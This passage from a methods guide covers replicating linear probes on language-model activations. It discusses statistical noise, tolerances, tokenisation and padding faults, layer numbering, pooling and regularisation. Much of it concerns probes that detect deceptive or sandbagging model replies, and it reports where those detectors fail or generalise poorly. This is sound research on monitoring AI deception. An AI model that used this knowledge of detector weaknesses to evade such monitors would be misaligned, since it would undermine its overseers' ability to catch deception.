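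Some evidence also suggests that model size alone doesn't explain such large gaps. Bajwa and Poesio fell short of another published result, scoring 0.755 with a probe that detects high-stakes conversations, where McKenzie and colleagues had reported about 0.96. Bajwa and Poesio again suggest that model size is the reason. But they also cite a comparison by McKenzie and colleagues in which the same kind of probe scored 0.887 on an 8B model and 0.916 on a 70B model. That difference is about 0.03, much smaller than the gap of about 0.2. Detecting deception may depend more on model size than detecting high stakes does, but an experiment in which so many things changed together can't show whether it does.

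### How much of a gap is noise?

Even a perfect replication won't give exactly the published number if it uses different test questions. If a probe's true accuracy is p and the test set has n questions, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured accuracy, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.8 and n = 2,000, the standard error is √(0.16/2,000) = 0.0089, or about 0.9 percentage points. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a measured accuracy of about 78% to 82% would be unsurprising.

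When two pipelines answer the same questions, most of this noise cancels. Suppose both score about 80% on 2,000 questions and disagree on 60, with the first right on 35 of those and the second on 25. The difference is ten questions, or 0.5 percentage points. Its standard error is about √60/2,000, or 0.4 points, compared with 1.3 points if each pipeline had its own 2,000 questions. This is a good reason to release the score for each example as well as the average.

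The AUROC needs a different formula, because each example takes part in many comparisons. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used approximation in 1982. For an AUROC of A, measured on d deceptive and h honest dialogues,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (h − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (dh)

Here Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random deceptive dialogues both score above one honest dialogue, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one deceptive dialogue scores above two honest ones.

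Apollo's graded Roleplaying data has 203 deceptive dialogues and 84 honest ones, so a test set of one fifth contains about 41 and 17. With A = 0.94, Q₁ is 0.887, Q₂ is 0.911 and A² is 0.884. The numerator is 0.056 + 0.128 + 0.437 = 0.621, and dividing by 41 × 17 = 697 gives SE² = 0.00089, so the standard error is 0.030. Using all 287 dialogues reduces it to 0.013. The formula is only a rough guide, since treating honest dialogues as the positive class gives 0.042 and 0.019 instead.

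These standard errors cover only the choice of test examples. Accuracy also varies with the choice of training examples, and for LAT this variation can be large. When Zou and colleagues trained LAT on 15 random samples of ARC-Challenge questions and tested it on TruthfulQA, the accuracies for the 13B chat model had a mean of 49.6% and a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The mean of 15 runs is uncertain by only about 1.2 points, but a single run could easily be five points away from it. They also warn that a small fraction of runs may do much worse than the reported mean, when the few training examples happen to share some superficial feature. If a single run gives a low score, it makes sense to run LAT another ten times before looking for a bug.

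### A threshold of 0.94

The researcher who recomputed Apollo's AUROCs in August 2026 then trained new probes on five smaller models to test whether a probe trained on one deception dataset works on another. Before running those tests, the researcher recorded a minimum AUROC of 0.94 that the pipeline had to reach on Roleplaying with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A single split into training and test data gave accuracies from 0.88 to 0.97 depending on the random seed, which is about the spread one would expect with a standard error of 0.03. The researcher then switched to five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four, so every dialogue is used for testing once. The result was 0.9365, which is 0.0035 below the minimum, and the researcher reported the miss and continued.

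That was reasonable, because the shortfall is about a quarter of a standard error and so is no evidence of a fault. The threshold required more precision than the data could provide. A pipeline with a true AUROC of exactly 0.94 would fail about half the time, and only one with a true AUROC near 0.96 would pass reliably. The switch to cross-validation also counts in the researcher's favour, because the researcher made it before there were any cross-dataset results and it meant not reporting a lucky seed that had scored 0.97.

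A miss still counts as a miss even when it is too small to be evidence of a fault. The researcher gave two further arguments that the code was sound. If the activation extractor had failed, the AUROC would have been near 0.5. The AUROC also rose with model size, from 0.863 for a 1B Llama to 0.908 for the 3B and 0.936 for the 8B.

The argument about 0.5 works for complete failures, such as activations matched to the wrong dialogues, but not for partial ones. An extractor that reads a neighbouring layer or includes some wrong tokens returns vectors that still contain most of the information. The researcher's code had a fault of this kind. It sometimes started a new assistant message where it should have continued an existing one, but it still scored 0.9365. The trend with model size has the same weakness. If larger models carry a clearer signal at the right layer, they probably also carry a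 clearer one at the layer next to it.

The choice of 0.94 is also hard to justify. It is slightly below Apollo's 0.964, but Apollo trained on short facts and tested on Roleplaying, while this probe was trained and tested on different Roleplaying dialogues, which is usually much easier. Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes within the same dataset on Gemma 2 9B and reached at least 0.993 on nine of ten deception datasets. By that standard 0.9365 looks low, though the comparison is rough because Gemma had written the replies itself and the datasets were not all the same.

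The difference in training data is probably also the main reason this probe scored 0.9365 and Bajwa and Poesio's scored 0.706 on the same 8B model, with scenarios from the same source. So a linear probe can separate honest from deceptive Roleplaying replies using the smaller model's activations, although Bajwa and Poesio's probe, which was trained on facts, mostly didn't.

Continuing was defensible for an exploratory study that disclosed the miss. But the check supports only the claim that the extraction code wasn't completely broken, which is weaker than the threshold implied. It would have been better to run Apollo's released code on Llama-3.1-8B and compare the two pipelines on the same model and dialogues.

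### Agreement with one's own earlier result

In a September 2026 follow-up, the same researcher used a different check, requiring the new code to reproduce an AUROC of 0.2207 from the August study. A probe trained on Roleplaying with Llama-3.2-3B had scored that on sandbagging. The tolerance, set in advance, was ±0.020, and the new code gave 0.2204.

This is a useful test of whether the code changed by accident between the two studies. As the researcher pointed out, it doesn't replicate Apollo's result, because both numbers come from the researcher's own pipeline and any fault in the August code could reappear in September. The mistake with assistant messages was present in both runs, and the check passed. When the researcher later corrected the mistake, the AUROC was 0.218, which is also within 0.020 of the old value, so the check would have passed with or without the bug.

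The tolerance was too wide for this kind of comparison. When both runs use the same model, training data and test dialogues, their results should differ only by tiny rounding errors. The tolerance was slightly larger than the standard error the researcher had estimated for AUROCs of this kind (0.012 to 0.016), but that measures sampling error, which doesn't apply here. A tolerance of 0.001 would have allowed the observed difference of 0.0003 and caught the correction.

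The right tolerance depends on what has changed. A figure recomputed from released scores should match to the last printed digit. Rerunning the code should give a very close figure, allowing for differences between graphics cards. New code with new test examples needs room for sampling error. With a different model, the standard error measures the precision of the new AUROC, but not how far it should be from the old one.

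### Setting a tolerance in advance

A tolerance should be wide enough that working code rarely fails and narrow enough that the faults a researcher cares about rarely pass. If working code scores 80% on 2,000 questions and the researcher wants to catch any fault that lowers accuracy by five points, a threshold of 77.5% is suitable. Working code would fail less than 1% of the time, and faulty code would pass less than 1% of the time. A test set of 41 deceptive and 17 honest dialogues is too small for any threshold to keep both error rates that low. If working code has an AUROC of 0.94 and faulty code 0.89, a threshold of 0.915 fails the working code about 20% of the time and passes the faulty code about 27% of the time. Reducing both rates requires more data or a paired comparison on the same dialogues.

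Researchers should write down the tolerance before seeing the result, because almost any number looks close enough to someone who wants it to be. Kumar, who tested four theories of how models represent deception, fixed every prediction before collecting data. One prediction was that if deception is a single direction, a probe trained on any one dataset should reach an AUROC of at least 0.90 on all the others. None of the four models came near that, and because the threshold was set in advance, no one could argue that 0.57 was a partial success. It also helps to write down what will happen after a miss. Otherwise the researcher has to decide whether 0.9365 is good enough when stopping would be most inconvenient.

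A common mistake is to run an ordinary significance test and treat "no significant difference" as a successful replication. A small enough test set will nearly always give that result, however bad the code is. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher chooses a margin, such as three points, and claims a match only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. (The usual 5% error rate goes with a 90% interval here because the method consists of two one-sided tests.)

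Suppose the published accuracy is 86% and the new code scores 85%. With 2,000 questions, and treating the published figure as exact, the interval for the difference runs from −2.3 to +0.3 points, which is inside the margin. With 200 questions, it runs from −5.2 to +3.2 points. An ordinary test would find no significant difference in either case, but only the larger experiment shows that the two accuracies are close.

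When checking code, the upper limit often doesn't matter, because the usual concern is that a bug has lowered the probe's accuracy, although bugs can also raise it. If the upper limit is ignored, a result passes when the lower end of its interval clears the threshold. The interval around 0.9365 runs from about 0.91 to 0.96, so the August pipeline would have met a minimum of 0.91 but would have needed to score about 0.96 to meet a minimum of 0.94.

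### When the published figure is the best of many

Even without bugs, published figures tend to be too high. Researchers usually try many layers, prompts and methods. If they report the best result and choose it on the same examples they use to measure it, the figure reflects luck as well as quality, and a replicator won't have the same luck.

Suppose ten layers all have a true AUROC of 0.94, and the errors in measuring them are independent. The highest of ten such measurements is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. With 58 test dialogues this makes the best layer look like 0.98, and with all 287 it looks like 0.96. Real layers share the same test dialogues and have similar activations, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. The standard way to avoid it is to choose on one set of examples and measure on another, as mishajw did in *How well do truth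 probes generalise?*

Zou and colleagues report TruthfulQA accuracies for two ways of choosing the layer. In one experiment, they trained LAT on six sample questions with the 13B chat model. Accuracy was 54.2% when they chose the layer using those same six questions, and 64.2% when they reported whichever layer did best. Across all three model sizes and three sets of training examples, the best layer beat the chosen one by an average of three percentage points. The main text rightly includes only the lower figures, so those are the ones to reproduce.

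However, luck can't explain the whole ten points. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the standard error is about 1.7 points. If all 40 layers were equally good, the highest score would be expected to beat the average by less than four points. Some layers must have been better, and six questions were too few to identify them. A replicator with a larger validation set might therefore beat 54.2% legitimately.

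Natarajan and colleagues also report averages for probes chosen in different ways. Apollo's instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across their ten datasets. They then tried instructions aimed at particular kinds of deception, such as evasion or bluffing. The single probe that did best on validation data averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797, a gain of 0.108, which they describe as a ceiling.

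To see how much of the gain from picking the best probe was luck, they split each dataset in half, chose the best of 16 probes on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The winner came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the choice was only partly luck. Its reliability varies a lot between datasets, even among the five from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they believe. On the "known facts" set, choosing the best probe raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697, and the same probe won in nine of ten random splits. On "doubling down", the AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.727, but the rankings on the two halves had a correlation of only 0.20. Someone replicating these results should expect to get close to 0.697 on the first set and to fall short of 0.727 on the second.

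The position of the best layer is an even worse target for reproduction than its score. Kumar trained probes at every layer of four Gemma 3 models, and the best layer in each had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on simple instructed lies. For the 4B model, which has 34 layers, the best was layer 33. But when Kumar resampled the data thousands of times and found the best layer each time, the median was layer 6 and the 95% interval ran from layer 1 to layer 32. The two analyses differ slightly, because Kumar had excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. When many layers are almost perfect, small random differences in the data determine which one scores highest. If someone repeats the experiment and finds the peak at layer 12, that is not a failed replication, provided that the AUROC there is also close to 0.998.

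## Could the activations be the wrong ones?

If a probe reaches 60% on ARC-Easy when the researcher expected 80%, it makes sense to check the probe's input first, because no classifier can make up for activations from the wrong model, token or layer.

A plot of accuracy at every layer can help show whether the activations are the wrong ones. When the probe reads the last token and every prompt ends in the same word, accuracy should start at chance, climb through the early layers and level off around the middle layers. Some faults lower the whole curve, while others shift it sideways or affect only one end.

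### The text that the model receives

Llama-2-13b and its chat version have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, so code meant for one also runs on the other. Zou and colleagues compared the 7B versions by training LAT on ARC-Challenge and testing it on TruthfulQA at each layer. The chat model kept a clear representation of truthfulness through almost all the middle and late layers, but the base model's accuracy often declined in the late ones. If accuracy falls in the late layers, the code may have loaded the base model by mistake.

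This is a weak clue, since it comes from one model size and one test set. At the best layer, probe accuracy probably differs by only a few points between the two versions, so loading the wrong one is unlikely to explain a drop from 80% to 60%. A better test is to ask the loaded model a question. A chat model usually answers and stops, while a base model often goes on to write more questions.

Text given to a Llama model should also begin with a special start token. The token carries no information about the question, but later tokens attend heavily to it, so leaving it out changes their activations too. Whether the code adds the token can depend on a default. For example, TransformerLens, a library that records activations for interpretability research, has a setting for this, documented in *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module*.

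The opposite mistake, a doubled start token, is common with chat models. These models expect special markers around each message. A chat template is the code that inserts these markers, and it normally adds the start token too. If the researcher's code uses the template to turn the chat into text and then tokenises that text, the tokenizer may add a second start token, as irvingjr reported in *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to its Transformers library, recommends either letting the template do the tokenising or stopping the tokenizer from adding special tokens when it processes the text.

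Either mistake can affect every layer after the embedding. If the training and test prompts share the mistake, the probe can partly adapt to it. The damage is likely to be worse when only one set has it, for instance because a researcher trained on plain statements and tested on chats.

The wrong chat template can do more harm. Two chat models built on the same Mistral base model use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes such models drastically worse. That warning is about the models' answers, and the effect on a probe may be smaller.

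The template also determines where the prompt ends. One option adds the markers that open a new reply from the model, and another leaves the final message open for the model to continue. Code that reads the last token might read the word "is", a marker that closes the user's message, or a marker that opens the reply. With some reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering, inserting the start of an answer also closes the thinking section, so the activations come from a prompt whose thinking section is closed but empty.

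All these faults are visible in the tokens. The researcher should decode the exact list of numbers the model receives, one token at a time, and print the first few tokens and the last ten with the read position marked. Printing the original text isn't enough, because the code adds the start token and the markers later.

### Padding and truncation

Models process prompts in batches, and all the prompts in a batch must have the same number of tokens, so the tokenizer fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. Transformers pads on the right by default, according to the change log entry in SemanticDiff's *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline*. The last position of a shorter prompt then holds padding, so code that reads the last position gets the wrong activation.

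An attention mask keeps the real tokens from attending to the padding, but it doesn't stop code from reading the activation at a padding position. In *The effect of padding_side*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asked why right padding changed a model's output even with the mask in place, then found that the code was taking its prediction from a padding position.

In a batch of eight prompts of different lengths, right padding leaves only the longest with a real token at the end. If the probe is 85% accurate on that prompt and at chance (50%) on the other seven, its overall accuracy is 85/8 + 7 × 50/8 = 54%. The true figure may be higher, because padding tokens can still attend to the real tokens before them. The drop in accuracy appears at every layer. It depends on the batch size, which shouldn't affect a probe, and disappears when the batch size is one.

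The direct test is to run about twenty prompts of different lengths, both one at a time and in a batch, and compare the activations. Small rounding differences are normal, but a padding token's activation will look completely different. Hugging Face's *Text generation* recommends padding on the left when a model generates text, which also puts a real token in the last position of every prompt. Code that averages over tokens has to exclude the padding, whichever side it is on.

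When a prompt exceeds the length limit, the tokenizer usually truncates it by dropping the end, as a diagram in The Coatless Professor's *transformers cheatsheet* shows. In the RACE template, the end contains the candidate answer and the sentence about whether it is correct. If the cut comes before the answer, the prompts with the right and wrong answers become identical, and so do their activations. The probe then gives both prompts the same label and gets exactly one of them right.

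If this happens to 30% of the pairs, and the probe is 50% accurate on those and 80% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy falls to 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%. Choosing a different layer can't recover the loss. A plot of accuracy against prompt length will show a sudden drop near the limit, and checking for prompts whose length exactly equals the limit will usually find the affected ones.

### Which layer is layer 12?

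Libraries number layers differently. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the hidden states that Transformers returns include the embedding output, which is each token's vector before any layer has acted on it, followed by the output of each layer. A 40-layer model therefore has 41 entries. Python counts from zero, so entry 0 is the embedding output and entry 12 is the output of the twelfth layer. But layer 12 in the model's own code is the thirteenth layer, because the code counts layers from zero too, and its output is entry 13.

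TransformerLens names a layer's input and output separately. `blocks.12.hook_resid_pre` is the input to that thirteenth layer and corresponds to entry 12, while the layer's output corresponds to entry 13. Papers that give the depth as a percentage add another ambiguity. Apollo's 27.5% is exactly layer 22 of 80, but in a model with 32 layers it comes to 8.8, which one programmer might round to 9 and another truncate to 8.

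Reading activations from one layer too early or too late shifts the accuracy-by-layer curve by one layer. In the middle of the model, where neighbouring layers are similar, this usually lowers accuracy only slightly. The mistake matters more when someone applies a saved probe to the wrong layer, because the probe's direction and threshold were fitted to a different layer's activations.

The embedding provides a free negative control. If every prompt ends in "is" and the probe reads that token, then entry 0 is the same vector for every example, and a probe can't do better than always guessing the more common label. An accuracy above that means that the code isn't reading the embedding, or that the last token varies between prompts. (Older models such as GPT-2 add information about position at this stage, so their entry 0 also reveals the length of the prompt.)

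The last entry in the list may not be the raw output of the last layer, because the model rescales its final activation before predicting a word. In Llama, this normalisation divides the vector by the typical size of its components and then multiplies each component by a learned constant. Hugging Face notes that some models normalise the final hidden state they return, so that state may differ from the last entry. This affects only the last point on the curve, so if accuracy jumps or dips only there, the normalisation is a likely cause and the other layers are probably fine.

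### When the library changes the numbers

Two researchers can use the same model, prompt, token and layer and still get different activations, because some libraries alter the model's weights when they load it. For years, TransformerLens did this by default. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new way of loading models that keeps the original weights. TransformerLens still supports the old way, and the new one has an optional mode that makes the same changes. But if someone updates only the loading line of an old script, the rest of the script will produce different numbers than before.

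One of the changes subtracts an average from all the weights that write to the residual stream, as TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* explains. The components of each activation then average zero. If x is an original activation and m is the average of its components, the new activation x′ is x with m subtracted from every component. For a probe with weights w,

w·x = w·x′ + m × (sum of the weights in w)

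A difference-in-means probe fitted to the altered activations has weights that sum to zero, so it gives the same scores on the original ones. A probe fitted to the original activations may have weights that don't sum to zero, in which case running it on the altered ones changes every score by an amount that depends on m. Fitting a new probe to the altered activations avoids the problem almost entirely, because the alteration removes only one direction out of several thousand. The alteration can therefore ruin a saved probe, but it is a poor explanation for low accuracy in a newly trained one.

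This change leaves a model's predictions the same only if the model's normalisation already subtracts the average. Llama's doesn't, so a library has to skip the step for Llama models. Merging the normalisation's constants into the next layer's weights is another change. It doesn't affect the residual stream, but it does affect probes that read activations just after the normalisation.

Numerical precision usually matters less. Many people run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps about two or three significant digits. Near 1,000, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 4 apart, so adding 0.3 to 1,000 gives 1,000. This rounding can distort an average over tokens or the sum w·x if one component is very large. Converting the activations to 32-bit numbers before averaging or fitting avoids this distortion, but it can't restore digits the model has already lost.

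Rounding matters more in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token uses, so the average difference between two runs can hide much larger differences at a few tokens. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the errors in output scores in half-precision tests on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model. To test for precision problems, the researcher can run a small sample in 32-bit and compare the activations token by token at several layers. Rounding errors tend to grow with depth, while a wrong token or layer gives a large difference straight away.

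### Recomputing the model's output

A researcher can check the stored activations by using them to reproduce the model's next-word prediction. The researcher takes the final layer's activation at the last token, applies the final normalisation unless the library has already done so, and multiplies by the matrix that turns an activation into a score for each word in the vocabulary. Once converted to probabilities, these scores should match the model's own output.

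The comparison should use probabilities rather than raw scores, because some versions of TransformerLens add the same constant to every score, which doesn't change the probabilities. If the probabilities match, the code has stored the right token's activations at the last layer and handled the normalisation properly. If they match only when the researcher skips the normalisation, the library had already applied it.

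A similar test can check whether the stored activations came from the layer that the probe is meant to read. The researcher runs the model again, replaces that layer's output with the stored activations for every token, and runs the remaining layers as usual. The prediction should stay the same. If the stored activations came from the next layer, the model would in effect apply that next layer twice, and the prediction would normally change.

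Neither version can detect a bad prompt. If the prompt has a doubled start token, the model makes its prediction from that faulty prompt and the activations will reproduce the prediction perfectly, so decoding the tokens is still necessary.

### A few enormous numbers

Even correctly extracted activations can mislead a probe. In many language models, a few components are far larger than the rest at a few token positions, often including the start token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect of these components in ten models and found that between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in middle-layer activations lay along a single direction. The paper is about sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, but the same variance can mislead any probe that looks for the direction of greatest variation, as LAT does.

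Leaving out the first position reduced that direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share was still 99.7%, so skipping the start token doesn't always work.

These percentages cover all token positions together. A probe that reads only the last token may miss the huge values, but a probe that averages over the whole prompt includes them. Suppose the start token has a value of 1,000 in one component, the other tokens have values near zero there, and correct and incorrect answers differ by about 1 in another component. The average in the large component is then 25 for a 40-token prompt and 20 for a 50-token prompt. That difference of 5 is much larger than the difference due to correctness, so LAT would find a direction that tracks prompt length.

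This fault might lower the middle of the curve but not the end. Delisle and Tan found that the dominant direction in Pythia-1.4B accounted for much less of the variance at the final layer. The researcher can check for this fault by printing the length of the activation vector at each token of one prompt. If one token's vector is hundreds of times longer than its neighbours', repeating the fit without that token will show whether it affects the result.

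### Which token should the probe read?

Sometimes the code reads exactly the token that the researcher intended, but another token would have worked better. Zou and colleagues normally read the last token, but they also tried the word "truthfulness" near the end of the prompt, which Llama-2 splits into "truth", "ful" and "ness". They trained LAT on ARC-Challenge and tested it there and on TruthfulQA, with ordinary prompts and with misleading ones in which the user suggests an answer. The 13B chat model had these accuracies:

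| Token | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Challenge, misleading | TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA, misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| last | 66.2 | 49.6 | 49.7 | 37.8 |
| "truth" | 58.7 | 53.1 | 56.8 | 56.2 |
| "ful" | 57.7 | 54.0 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| "ness" | 60.0 | 49.0 | 44.1 | 39.0 |

(All accuracies are percentages, averaged over 15 trials.)

On ordinary ARC-Challenge prompts, reading from a position other than the last token lowers accuracy by 6.2 to 8.5 points. On TruthfulQA, accuracy at "truth" is 7.1 points higher than at the last token and 12.7 points higher than at "ness", two tokens later in the same word. So a small error in the read position can lower accuracy more than many bugs do. The best position also depends on the test. With misleading prompts, accuracy on TruthfulQA falls to 37.8% at the last token but barely changes at "truth".

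The token positions are hard to reproduce from the paper alone. Zou and colleagues give the three parts of "truthfulness" as the eighth, seventh and sixth tokens from the end. In their printed template, which ends "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is", they should be the seventh, sixth and fifth, if each of the other words is one token. The position given for "happiness" in another template is also off by one. The real prompts probably had an extra token at the end, perhaps a space. Anyone who counts back eight tokens in the printed template would use the activation at "of" instead of "truth".

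Searching for the word is safer than counting, but the search can find the wrong occurrence. The template also contains "truthfulness" near the beginning, before the question, so the activation there is the same for every question and answer. Code that stops at the first match would produce chance accuracy at every layer.

The read position also changes the expected shape of the curve. When Zou and colleagues used LAT to identify the happier of two situations, reading from the word "happiness" worked well in the middle layers, while reading from the last token worked well in the middle and later layers. A decline in the late layers could therefore mean that the code is reading from a word in the middle of the prompt.

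The main alternative to reading one token is averaging over all of them. The research group EleutherAI compared averaging with reading the last token, using activations from Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B. Averaging generally worked better on MOSAIC, a collection of datasets that includes news articles, product reviews and questions from bank customers. Reading the last token generally worked better on datasets from an earlier study, *Neurons in a Haystack*.

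Both results are possible in a simple model where each of n tokens has independent noise of size σ. If only the last token carries a signal, of size a, averaging divides the signal by n but the noise by only √n, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from a/σ to a/(σ√n). If every token carries the signal, averaging leaves the signal at a and the ratio rises to a√n/σ. With 100 tokens, averaging lowers the ratio tenfold in the first case and raises it tenfold in the second. Real tokens have correlated noise, so the effects should be smaller, but a topic that runs through a whole article is closer to the case where averaging helps.

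EleutherAI also tested attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. In the simplest version, the weight of token t is proportional to e^(q·x + pt), where x is the token's activation and the probe learns q and p. If both are zero, the probe takes a plain average, and as p grows without limit, it uses only the last token. A more flexible version, with eight sets of weights, mostly beat averaging on MOSAIC. On the *Neurons in a Haystack* datasets, it wasn't clearly better than using the last token, even though it could have learned to do the same. This suggests that training didn't reliably find the right weights, so an attention probe is a useful comparison but not a substitute for testing the simpler rules.

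### The same responses, pooled two ways

The researcher who recomputed Apollo's AUROCs used the September 2026 follow-up to test pooling directly. In the earlier study, probes trained on Roleplaying and tested on sandbagging had scored between 0.157 and 0.273 across five models, which means they usually rated honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones. The researcher suspected that the difference in format was the cause, because a probe that averages over the whole reply might react to it. The Roleplaying replies are free conversation, while the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers with reasoning and special tags.

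The researcher scored the sandbagging replies in their original form, with the tags removed, and with the whole reply replaced by "After considering the question, my answer is" followed by the selected answer. In exploratory tests, removing the tags made no meaningful difference. The fixed sentence raised the AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B but had almost no effect on Gemma 2 9B.

The Llama results also led the researcher to compare averaging over the whole reply with averaging over its last four tokens. After fixing this plan, the researcher ran the main test on Llama-3.2-3B, which had been part of the earlier study but not of the exploratory work. Each pooling rule had its own probe, trained on 287 Roleplaying examples. The test set had 912 sandbagging replies, and the AUROCs were:

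| Tokens averaged | Original reply | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The fixed sentence raised the AUROC under one pooling rule and lowered it under the other. The researcher's main measure, the difference between the two changes, was 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). The interval accounts for the choice of test replies but not the choice of training examples, because the researcher didn't retrain the probes.

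Most of that 0.400 comes from the original replies, where the two pooling rules differ by 0.356, compared with only 0.043 on the fixed sentence. That makes sense, because the fixed sentence has only about ten tokens if the answer is a single letter, so the last four make up much of it. On the original replies, the two rules average very different text.

The probe on the whole reply separated honest from deceptive replies much better than the probe on the last four tokens, but in the wrong direction. Its AUROC of 0.221 means that honest replies outscored deceptive ones 78% of the time, so reversing the probe's sign would give 0.779. These results therefore don't show that the last four tokens contain more information about deception. Replacing the reply with the fixed sentence removed most of the whole-reply probe's separation.

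The experiment can't show what caused the separation. The fixed sentence removed the model's reasoning along with the format, and the labels still described the original replies. The two pooling rules also used different probes, so the effect of pooling the training data is mixed with the effect of pooling the test data. Running each probe on both kinds of pooled test data would help separate these two effects.

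Subject matter is another possible cause. The questions came from MMLU and from WMDP, which tests hazardous knowledge, and knowing only which set a question came from was enough to predict whether the reply was deceptive with an AUROC of 0.946. The fixed sentence also had opposite effects under the two pooling rules within each set, but this is weak evidence against subject matter as the cause because there were only 21 deceptive MMLU replies and 29 honest WMDP replies.

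After the main analysis, the researcher found the mistake with assistant messages, which affected Roleplaying examples that already contained the start of the model's reply. The researcher confirmed that the old code reproduced the saved activations exactly, then corrected the training examples and repeated the test. The main estimate changed from 0.400 to 0.395, and none of the four AUROCs changed by more than 0.009.

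A similar mistake could have a larger effect in other experiments, for example with a probe that reads only the first token of each reply. But in this experiment, the choice between two reasonable pooling rules changed the AUROC about forty times as much as the bug did. A replicator who knows the model, the layer and the published AUROC, but not which tokens the authors averaged, could miss that AUROC by 0.356 without any bug.

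## Could the fitting or the scoring account for a low figure?

If a probe still scores 60% on ARC-Easy after a researcher has decoded the tokens and checked the stored activations, the remaining things to check are the code that fits the probe and the code that turns its scores into an accuracy. Both usually run quickly once the activations are on disk, so thorough testing takes little time. The best first check is the probe's accuracy on its own training set.

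### The training set as a test

An activation in Llama-2-13B has 5,120 numbers. Suppose we have 400 of them and want a probe that gives a score of exactly +1 to each correct example and −1 to each incorrect one. This means solving 400 equations of the form w·x = y, one per example, with 5,120 unknown weights. If the activations are in general position, which here means that none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the equations always have a solution. Writing X for the matrix that has the activations as its rows, one solution is

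w = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

The argument works for any labels y, including shuffled ones, so a logistic regression with no penalty on large weights should reach 100% accuracy on these 400 examples. If it doesn't, the formula can help find the cause. If the formula gives 100% and the logistic regression doesn't, the optimiser probably stopped too early, or the code scales the activations differently when fitting and when predicting. If XXᵀ has no inverse, some examples' activations are linear combinations of others'. Truncated prompts can cause this by giving examples with opposite labels identical activations, and no probe can classify both correctly.

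Reaching 100% on the training set isn't evidence about the model, because the probe would also reach 100% with shuffled labels. The test also doesn't apply to every method. Difference-in-means and LAT don't minimise errors on the training set, so they can score 80% on it without a bug. Logistic regression with a strong penalty can too.

### What the penalty does

Most researchers do use a penalty, sometimes without realising it. scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a standard Python implementation, adds one by default. With n examples and labels y of +1 or −1, the loss is

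J(w, b) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2n)‖w‖²

The first term is small when the probe gives the right labels a high probability. In the second term, ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ is the strength of the penalty.

When dimensions outnumber examples and λ is zero, this loss usually has no minimum. Once the probe classifies every training example correctly, doubling w and b reduces the loss on every example, and doubling them again reduces it further. The weights keep growing until the code stops. Any positive λ prevents this, and setting the derivative to zero gives

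w = (1/λ) Σ (1 − pᵢ) yᵢ xᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the probe gives to the right label of example i. So w is a weighted sum of the training activations. With a weak penalty, most of the pᵢ end up near 1, and the few hard examples largely determine the direction. With a very strong penalty, and equally many examples of each class, every pᵢ stays near ½. All examples then count equally, and logistic regression turns into difference-in-means.

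Too strong a penalty rarely ruins the ranking of examples, but it can ruin the accuracy if the classes are unequal. Suppose one training example in four is correct. With so strong a penalty, the bias fits that proportion and every predicted probability stays near 25%, so with a threshold of 50% the probe labels every example as incorrect. Its accuracy is 75% however good its AUROC is. scikit-learn has a "balanced" option that gives rarer classes more weight. With 100 correct and 300 incorrect examples, the weights are 2 and 0.67, which moves the predicted probabilities to around 50%.

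It's easy to set the penalty backwards because scikit-learn's parameter C is the inverse of the penalty's strength, so λ = 1/C. If Apollo's λ of 10 refers to a loss of the same form, the right value is C = 0.1, and a replicator who enters C = 10 gets a penalty 100 times too weak. The development version of scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* replaces C with alpha, which multiplies the penalty, so anyone who updates an old script by renaming the parameter but keeping the number will reverse its meaning.

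The effect of λ also depends on the scale of the activations. If one pipeline divides them all by 10, the weights have to be ten times larger to give the same scores, and the penalty becomes 100 times larger. Standardising each dimension avoids this, provided the code applies the training set's means and standard deviations to the test set too. Trying several penalty strengths is a more general remedy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tried ten values of C between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁵ and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data. If accuracy jumps from 60% to 80% somewhere in that range, the penalty was causing the low figure.

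### Too few steps or too few examples

By default, scikit-learn stops after 100 iterations, whether or not it has found the minimum. It records the number of iterations it used, so a value of exactly 100 suggests that the researcher should raise the limit and fit the probe again. (Without a penalty, hitting the limit on separable data is normal, because there is no minimum to find.)

The choice of optimiser can affect accuracy even for a simple probe. EleutherAI trained probes on averaged activations with two optimisers, LBFGS and AdamW, and LBFGS generally gave higher accuracy. Because the problem is convex, two optimisers given the same loss should reach the same solution. A gap in accuracy suggests that one of them stopped before converging, or that they penalised large weights differently.

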